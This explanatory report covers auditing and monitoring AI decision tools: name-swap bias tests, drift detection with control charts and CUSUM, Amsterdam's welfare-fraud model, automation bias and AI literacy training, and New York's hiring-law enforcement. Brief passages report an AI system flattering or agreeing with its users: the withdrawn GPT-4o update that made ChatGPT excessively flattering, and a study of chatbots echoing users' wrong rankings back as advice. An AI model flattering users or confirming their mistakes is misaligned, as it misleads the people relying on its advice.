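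The employer could take a random 500 of its applications and run each through the tool twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose 430 get the same result both times. Of the other 70, the tool recommends 45 only under the man's name and 25 only under the woman's. The man's name therefore raises the selection rate by 20/500, or four percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, the auditor divides the difference between 45 and 25 by the square root of their sum:

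(45 − 25)/√70 ≈ 2.4

A value above 1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time if the names made no difference. A language model may also give two different answers to the same text, so the auditor should run some unchanged copies as well. If the answer changes for 60 in 500 of those copies, most of the 70 changes are noise, and only the imbalance between 45 and 25 is evidence of bias.

The employer can compare this result with its selection rates, which were ten points apart. About four of those points seem to come from the name, and the other six from differences elsewhere in the applications. Some of those differences, such as a required licence, may be relevant to the job, while others may not be. A tool that marks people down for a career break will reject more mothers than fathers, and changing the name won't reveal this because the break appears in both copies.

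The auditor could also remove the break, but then the two applications would no longer describe the same experience, and someone would have to decide whether the break should count. That is a judgement about the job, much like the question of business necessity under Title VII. Names can also suggest age, religion or social class as well as sex and race, so the auditor needs many names for each group. A result obtained with one set of instructions may not hold after the provider changes them.

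Some employers remove names before the tool reads an application. The tool will then automatically pass a test that changes only the applicant's name, even if it still recommends 50% of men and 40% of women.

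## What has to be checked again, and how often?

An organisation has to keep checking a system's accuracy, its results for different groups and the way staff use it, because all three can change after launch. Specialists have not agreed on how often. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held with more than 200 of them. The participants left open how often to monitor and who should do it, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous.

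### Why a launch test expires

Suppose the employer tested its hiring tool in January and found that it was wrong in 6% of cases. By autumn, that figure may no longer hold, even though the software is the same. A nearby factory may have closed, bringing hundreds of applicants with unusual careers. A new online form may leave out the dates of past jobs, and the tool treats the missing dates as gaps in employment. Recruiters may have started using the score for jobs it wasn't designed for. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), from the US regulator of medical devices, lists similar causes in medicine, including changes in patients, clinical practice, incoming data and user behaviour.

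The provider can also change the software. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of its release because it made ChatGPT excessively flattering, although the company's main tests beforehand had looked good.

A change in patients disrupted a hospital alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software, made by the medical records company Epic, estimates each patient's risk from hospital records. Andrew Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts at 24 US hospitals rose by 43% in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since Covid-19 can cause sepsis, but staff could no longer assume that an alert meant the same thing as before the pandemic.

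Such changes may be common. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research by Vela and colleagues, who found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. The article warns that this doesn't mean 91% of the tools in use will get worse.

### Errors that never reach the records

The tool's recommendations also limit what the employer can later learn about it. Managers might rate 90% of the people hired through the tool as good workers, but the employer can't tell from those ratings how the 7,450 applicants it didn't recommend would have done. If the tool undervalues foreign degrees, the engineer isn't hired, and the employer never sees from her work that the tool was wrong.

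Retraining on such records can make the problem worse. Suppose a welfare office checks 800 claims from the east of a city and 200 from the west, and 10% of the claims in each area contain errors. It finds 80 errors in the east and 20 in the west. A model trained on these totals will rate the east as four times as risky, and the office will check even more claims there. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* warns of such feedback loops in tools that learn from their own outputs. The office could avoid this mistake by comparing errors per check. But if it checked only claims that already looked suspicious, it could not calculate how many errors the unchecked claims contained.

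To estimate how many suitable applicants the tool missed, the employer could interview a random sample of 200 from the 7,450 it passed over, without telling the interviewers about the tool's decision. If the interviewers find 24 of them suitable, or 12%, the tool probably missed about 890 suitable people that year. The margin of error is 4.5 percentage points, so the true number could be from about 560 to 1,230. To learn how well these applicants do the job, the employer would have to hire some of them.

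Having a recruiter read a random sample costs less, but she may share some of the tool's prejudices, for example against career breaks, even if she can't see its scores. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar check for software that clears X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would still read a random selection of the images the software had called normal.

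Sampling affects people differently depending on the decision. A random interview gives an applicant an extra chance, but a random fraud investigation burdens someone who has done nothing suspicious. A welfare office therefore has reason to keep the sample small and the checks light.

### What to measure, and who has the figures

Besides comparing groups, a quality assessment covers whether the system makes good decisions and whether people can get bad ones corrected. The employer would have to collect the figures from several places.

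| Measure | Who supplies it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against later outcomes | Managers, through staff appraisals | It covers only people who were hired |
| Errors by type, such as misread diplomas | Recruiters who review a random sample | The recruiters make mistakes too |
| Override rate | The tool's log | A low rate can mean a good tool or passive recruiters |
| Successful appeals | The human resources department | The number falls if appealing becomes harder |
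| Delay | The application system | It improves if recruiters rush |
| Complaints | The office that receives them | Applicants can't complain about errors they don't know about |
| Incidents, such as lost applications | IT staff and the provider | Staff may not recognise or report them |

Accuracy is the most informative figure, but it is also the last to become available. A manager needs months to judge a new employee, so an accuracy figure from December describes the tool as it was a year or more earlier. Rao and colleagues report that, more generally, true outcomes are often late, expensive or unavailable. The employer can check daily how often recruiters override the tool and what share of applicants it recommends, but a change in either is only a reason to investigate. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides among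 the practical warning signs. If recruiters suddenly override the tool twice as often, they may have noticed a fault that nobody has measured yet.

The provider knows when it changed the software and may have heard about errors from other customers. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that providers and deployers explicitly divide the monitoring through their purchasing arrangements. The employer's contract could require the provider to announce every update in advance and the employer to report errors to the provider.

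### Fixed dates, triggers and constant monitoring

A fixed schedule is easy to plan and enforce, which helps to explain why New York City requires yearly audits. But a fault can last until the next assessment. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time and the next assessment always finds it, it lasts half the interval on average. The employer would therefore process about 5,000 applications before finding the fault with yearly assessments, 1,250 with quarterly ones and 420 with monthly ones.

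Very short intervals can be impractical for a full assessment. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat once had to review its directive on automated decisions every six months. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, found that this schedule caused policy and operational problems and proposed a two-year interval, which the Secretariat adopted. This interval applies to reviews of the directive, not to reviews of each system.

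An organisation can also reassess a system after a specific event. Canadian departments must do so when a system's functions or scope change. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability* adds retraining, a new cut-off and changes in how the software handles its inputs to the list of reasons to reassess. If the employer raises its cut-off from 50 to 55, the tool will reject different people even though the model is the same. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all the pre-launch tests after a change to a model, since an improvement in one respect may cause harm in another.

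Triggers work only for changes that someone notices, and the applicant pool can change without anyone noticing. The employer therefore also needs to monitor the tool's results and decide in advance how to respond if they change. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop, and a plan for restoring the previous version. The employer's tool normally recommends 25% of applicants, so the employer might investigate if the monthly share falls below 20% or rises above 30%, and suspend the tool if it falls below 15%.

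The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat names four reasons to review an assessment more often: a high volume of cases, a large number of people affected, a rapidly changing environment, and a score in one of the two highest impact levels. A high volume also makes it easier to distinguish small changes from chance. A sensible schedule for the employer would be monthly monitoring, with a full assessment once a year and before accepting a new version.

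Many organisations do less. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), whose Mayo Clinic team has put 17 algorithms into use, found few published reports of practical experience with monitoring.

### Why frequent tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of the months in which nothing has changed. If the employer runs one such test a month and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

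1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

If it tests eight groups every month, it runs 96 tests, and the chance becomes:

1 − 0.95^96 ≈ 0.99

It should expect about five false alarms a year. The tests aren't independent when groups overlap, such as women and Asian women. The chance of at least one false alarm is then usually lower than 99%, but the average is still about five. Staff who have investigated five false alarms may not take the sixth alarm seriously.

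The simplest solution is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This is the *Bonferroni correction*, and for 96 tests it lowers the threshold to about 0.05%. Another solution is a *control chart*, which factories have used since the 1920s. The employer plots each month's result and investigates if it is more than three standard errors from the normal level, which happens by chance in about 0.3% of tests.

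Both solutions delay the detection of real problems. Suppose 333 women apply each month and the tool normally recommends 40% of them, but an update lowers the true rate to 34%. At the normal rate, the standard error of the monthly figure is √(0.40 × 0.60/333), or about 2.7 percentage points.

| Alarm limit | Chance of a false alarm in a year, with eight groups | Chance of detecting the drop in any one month | Average time to detection |
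|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level (1.96 standard errors) | 99% | 61% | 1.6 months |
| Control chart (3 standard errors) | 23% | 21% | 4.7 months |
| Bonferroni (3.47 standard errors) | 5% | 10% | 10 months |

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, recovers some of the lost speed by adding up small shortfalls. Each month the employer subtracts the women's rate from 40%, then subtracts another 3 points to allow for ordinary variation. It adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero, and investigates when the total exceeds 6. If the rate is 35%, 33% and 36% in three successive months, the total goes from 2 to 6 to 7, so the employer investigates in the third month. None of these rates would have crossed the control chart's lower limit of about 32%. With these settings, false alarms would be about as rare as with that limit, but the employer would detect the drop in less than three months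 on average.

Choosing the settings is difficult. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM to monitor differences in error rates between groups of simulated patients. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease, so a limit that suited one set could fail on another. The employer should therefore base its limits on its own past results instead of copying them from another company. It can also insert a known drop into old records and see how soon the alarm goes off. If it doesn't go off, the group may be too small for the test to detect the drop.

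### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested and corrected a welfare-fraud model thoroughly before launch, but still found bias when it used the model on real applicants. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Until then, caseworkers had chosen which applications to investigate, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation could delay payment and involve a demand for bank records or an unannounced home visit. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of errors and save €2.4 million a year.

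The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score that staff could trace back to the applicant's data. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data that can indicate ethnicity, such as postcodes. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public register, lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment. It also describes a human review process in which one employee checked each flagged application, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The city trained staff to use the model's output and wrote instructions to counter automation bias.

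The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It considered using the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

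The city then ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by a group of investigative journalists, gives these results:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
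| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, because flags on them were wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

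To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, it gave those with a non-Western nationality less weight and those with a Western nationality more. Among people who had not needed it, the city did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between needing investigation and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants. In a new test, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the last row grew, as did a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and people without children.

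In a live pilot in 2023, the model assessed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the model's cut-off too low. More than half of the past investigations used for training had been justified, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The training records came from people already under suspicion, so they did not represent ordinary applicants well. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer people, but it might not have removed the new bias, which nobody has fully explained.

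Chance may have contributed to the 22% difference. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, the 95% interval would run from 3% fewer wrongly flagged women to 54% more. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers assessed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced their screening. If caseworkers did not assess the same applications, the city could not tell how they would have treated those applicants.

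In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, would have liked about 12 more months of testing, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Those involved disagree about what went wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks the idea itself was wrong and no technical correction could have saved it. He had warned that a model that treated nationalities equally overall could still discriminate against migrant women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city went back to caseworkers who were also biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard, since nobody had systematically tried to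 correct the caseworkers' bias.

The pilot strongly supports live monitoring, because the correction that had balanced the results in one set of applications did not work in the next. It is weaker evidence that such a model can never be fair, because the city tried only one and stopped after a few months. Berkers is right that stopping the model did not make the old process fair. But de Zwart also objects to judging people by data on past behaviour, and better test results would not have resolved that objection.

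The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still states that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process does and selects applications better than staff do.

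## Do staff come to understand AI better?

People who carry out impact assessments often become more aware that AI can cause harm. There is much less evidence that they learn how a particular system goes wrong, or get better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones. All three could be called "understanding AI", but a person can have one without the others.

| | Example | How the employer could test it |
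|---|---|---|
| Awareness of risk | She knows that hiring software can discriminate | Ask her what could go wrong |
| Knowledge of the system | She knows that this tool sometimes misreads foreign diplomas | Ask her when the tool fails, and compare her answer with its known errors |
| Skill in judging output | She overrides the tool when it is wrong and follows it when it is right | Give her files with known answers |

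Interviews and opinion surveys mostly measure awareness. A recruiter who has just heard a talk on biased algorithms may answer the questions well and still approve an AI system's biased rejection of an engineer with a foreign degree.

### What people take away from an assessment

The 38 students in Johnson and Heidari's classroom study answered the same questions before and after completing an impact assessment. Each team used one of three forms: Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's template or a form from the US CIO Council, a group of federal technology chiefs. Afterwards, half the students changed which value, such as fairness or safety, they considered most urgent for their product. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. They also assigned somewhat more responsibility to machine learning experts.

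The students' new worries matched what their forms asked about. Five students who had used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody else did. Several who had used the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18, began to worry about children. A student with the Canadian form complained that no question had made the team think about which groups the product might harm most. An employer therefore can't count on its staff to think of foreign qualifications if its form doesn't mention them.

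The study reported no significance tests. Of the 19 students whose level of concern changed, 15 became more concerned. If concern had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. But teammates influence each other, so their answers weren't independent. There was also no control group, and students who had just discussed the product for an hour might have become equally worried. The second questionnaire came straight after the exercise, so the study didn't measure whether the effect lasted.

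*WeAudit* (2025) followed people for longer, surveying them four months after a session in which they looked for bias in AI image generators. Of the 17 who replied, 15 said the session had changed their awareness of how AI might cause harm, and about half said they had since looked for such problems in daily life. The participants were users of AI, not staff responsible for a system, and those who found the session useful may have been more likely to reply.

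*Privy* (2025) randomly assigned 24 people who develop AI products at work to write privacy impact assessments with either an AI assistant or a template, and 13 privacy experts rated the reports without knowing which was which. Because all 24 completed an assessment, the experiment can't show whether people learn more from doing one than they would have learned without it.

### Six years of studies in industry

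*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on issues such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, practitioners were more often aware of these issues and could explain why they mattered, even if they were not formally responsible for them.

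Most comparisons over time involve different people, so the later groups may have been more interested in the subject to begin with. Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

In early studies, developers sometimes found bias by accident or tested for it only after a public scandal. Since 2023, many have described regular fairness tests and standard documentation. Practitioners in continental Europe often said they first met these ideas through EU rules such as the GDPR, while those in the United States and Britain more often mentioned company policy and public debate. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and Deng and colleagues link this to the influence of privacy law. Like the students with their forms, practitioners seem to notice what they are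 required to consider.

Staff knowledge of AI has not kept up with awareness of its problems. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise or training. Some developers who knew about bias and were trying to address it didn't know how to do so properly. Some deleted people's sex from the data but left in details that could reveal it, such as career breaks. Others ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked measures to justify their model. Because the measures can conflict, a developer who tries enough of them has a good chance of finding one that makes the model look fair.

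It is hard to tell what caused the rise in awareness, because researchers interviewed people in 106 of the studies but ran controlled experiments in only two. A developer may credit a new company policy when the real cause was news coverage or an interested colleague. Andrew Selbst, who co-wrote the review, predicted that documentation might gradually change developers' habits. The findings fit that prediction, but they would look much the same if companies had instead started hiring people who already cared.

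The review also provides little information about people like the employer's recruiters, who use AI but don't build it, because it excluded studies that covered only end users or public-sector developers. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible-AI programme, and all nine had published research of the kind they were reviewing. Still, their finding that training lags behind awareness is not favourable to the industry.

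### Staff who thought it didn't apply to them

Some staff stay unconvinced even when their organisation makes a serious effort. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had written templates and training materials and coached the data scientists, who mostly ignored this support. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template. Another said she would use the assessment forms only if she had to, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

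When Nahar and colleagues asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none. They suspect that news stories had led staff to associate ethical problems with race and gender, so a project involving neither seemed safe. If so, awareness of one well-known risk had made it easier to overlook others, such as threats to privacy or safety. The observations come from a single organisation, so other workplaces may differ, and the organisation didn't allow recordings.

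In response, the researchers used a language model to write short fictional stories about harm caused by a practitioner's own system. They designed the stories to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, maintenance software learns that few people use a building's accessibility lift and postpones its repairs, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

They then asked 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI, to look for possible harms in their own projects. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave them either these surprising stories or more ordinary ones, also written by AI.

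| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

One participant, who worked on code-generation software, had dismissed responsible AI and listed no harms in the first task. After reading the surprising stories, the participant accepted that such software could work less well for code written by people who don't use English.

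Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the classroom study, but it shows attention more than knowledge. The researchers counted the kinds of harm people listed but did not measure how likely those harms were. Dramatic stories might lead staff to worry about unlikely dangers and neglect common ones. Two months later, the researchers contacted 25 participants, and nine replied, too few to show a lasting effect. The six who had read surprising stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection, while the three who had read ordinary stories reported little action.

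The employer could instead tell recruiters the true story of how the tool turned an engineering degree into a school certificate. Recruiters would learn that the tool can cause harm and where to look for the mistake.

### Does experience make better reviewers?

People who know more about AI don't necessarily rely on it less. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

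The table shows the estimated chance that someone changed their answer after AI advice.

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as having read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming or using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

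Horowitz and Kahn explain the pattern as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If the same applies to recruiters, a short introductory course could make them rely on the tool more. However, the experiment didn't test a course, and people with more background in AI may have differed in other ways. The figures for the highest levels also come from few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

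The main limitation is that these rates, like an override rate, count good and bad advice together. The experiment therefore shows how experience relates to reliance, but not whether experience improves judgement.

Experience in the subject seems to help a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer, tutors also got it wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the public. The two groups did not differ significantly without an AI suggestion.

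Experience made a bigger difference among radiologists, but even the experts often followed bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

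| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The high error rate and the simulated AI mean that these figures don't predict mistakes in real screening.

Working with AI could also weaken the expertise that review depends on. In a 2025 study at four Polish colonoscopy centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But if recruiters lost skill in the same way, they would be weaker reviewers after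 a few years with the tool, even if they felt more comfortable using it.

### Can training improve judgement?

Training can change how often people follow an AI without helping them tell when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates this difference with an experiment that varied how the screen presented the AI's advice, not how people were trained. The AI was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode 39% of its wrong advice but also 28% of its right advice, so they were correct in at most 64% of cases and would have done better by always following the AI. The different screens changed how often people accepted the advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

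The employer could test for this by giving its recruiters files with known answers before and after a course. The table shows two possible outcomes. The last column assumes the tool is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 real cases.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 40% | 10% | 150 |
| After a course that makes recruiters suspicious | 60% | 30% | 310 |
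| After a course that improves their judgement | 60% | 10% | 130 |

A test that used only planted errors could not distinguish the two courses, although the first doubles the number of wrong decisions. Even after the better course, the recruiters make more mistakes than the tool would alone. To do better than the tool, they would have to override fewer than 7% of its correct recommendations.

Training people to recognise fake images has often made them more suspicious of real images too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), however, reports that working analysts got better at recognising real images after a brief lesson from experts on the visible flaws in AI-generated ones. Recruiters may not be able to learn in the same way, because an application's score, such as 41 out of 100, has no visible flaws. They would need to know which kinds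 of application the tool misjudges.

Training may also improve the advice people get from AI without making them independent of it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Mistakes in users' own rankings carried over into the AI's advice and made the final answers worse. Training in how to write prompts reduced the direct copying of wrong rankings and improved the advice, but users' errors still spread. Likewise, if a recruiter tells a chatbot her first impression of a candidate, the chatbot may repeat it back to her as if confirming it.

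Doctors with AI training can still be misled by wrong advice from a model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which all the doctors could consult a language model and were free to ignore it. One group received advice without errors, and the other received wrong advice in some cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the advice was wrong in three of six cases, and average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in the group given wrong advice and 84.9% in the other. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them was about 23 percentage points lower.

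AI-Rx concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem". The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group of untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. It does show that an employer can't assume staff will catch errors just because they have completed a course.

### The AI literacy duty

The EU made training a legal matter in February 2025, when Article 4 of the AI Act began to apply. The article covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The Act defines *AI literacy* as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to make informed use of AI and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

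The Digital Omnibus weakened the duty in July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's comparison of the two texts shows.

| | Original Article 4 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Level required | "Sufficient" | No specific level for any individual |
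| Help from public bodies | None in this article | Practical examples from the European Commission, recommendations from the AI Board and support from member states |

Both versions cover staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf. Both also require the organisation to take account of what these people already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect.

The change is easy to defend as fair to employers, who can offer a good course but can't guarantee what each person learns. The original wording also required only their best efforts, but it directed those efforts towards a result. An organisation whose staff plainly didn't understand their system would have had to explain why its efforts had been enough. Under the new wording, it can more easily answer that it provided a course.

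From December 2027, recruiters who oversee a high-risk tool will also need the competence and training that Article 26 requires, so a general introduction to AI is unlikely to be enough for them.

Before the amendment, IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, published advice that divides staff into four training tiers: general, operational, technical and strategic. It gives human resources as an example of operational work, but also recommends the technical tier for roles with a substantial effect on other people. A recruiter fits both descriptions. She needs to know the tool's common errors and how to report new ones, but not how to build a model. IAPP also suggests reassessing training needs after incidents and significant changes to a system, because earlier training may be out of date.

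None of the experiments described here tested a course that an employer had introduced to comply with Article 4. The studies of analysts and doctors suggest what such courses might achieve, but an attendance list doesn't show what anyone learned. The employer could test its course by first training five of its ten recruiters, chosen at random, and then giving all ten the same 40 files, half of them with wrong recommendations. Each group would judge 100 wrong recommendations. If the trained group overrode 60 and the other group 40, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 14 points, or more if a few recruiters were much better than the rest. At 12 minutes a file, the test would take 80 hours of staff time and cost $4,800.

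## How does compliance work change?

Rules on AI create new routine work for organisations. Staff have to list the systems in use, complete assessments, get information from providers, send notices and keep records. Researchers know much less about whether this work changes the systems. In New York City, it is hard even to find out which employers are doing the work the law requires.

### Missing audits in New York City

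Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. Five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched for these documents as a job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer may have no audit because it uses no hiring tool, or because the law doesn't cover the way its recruiters use the score. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit but keep it private, or have posted it where few people would look. As outsiders, the students couldn't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer complies but can't confirm that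 it doesn't.

The true compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, but 9% if 200 did.

The employers that publish impact ratios may also be unusual. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them may explain why so few published ratios were below 0.8. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so employers that expect low ratios have a reason not to publish them.

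Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Suppose an audit would cost the employer $20,000. Skipping it would save money on average if the chance of receiving that maximum fine were below about 4%, or below about 11% if the fine were $500 a day. An employer reasoning this way would want to know how closely the city was checking.

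### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

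Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. One company could account for several violations, so the figures don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The department took the companies' names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed published audits, so its check left out every employer that had published no audit.

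The department had a workbook for such investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help. DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news article produced with AI assistance, reports only two. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Someone at the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because few applicants can tell whether an employer used a tool or whether the law covers it. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could also investigate without a complaint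 but rarely did.

Mayuga (2025), who led the department at the time, had already described some of the difficulties to the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*. The department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources. Mayuga promised "an education-first approach".

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and again cited its limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year and ask some of them to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the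 possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Without such a process, the department is still unlikely to notice an employer that publishes nothing.

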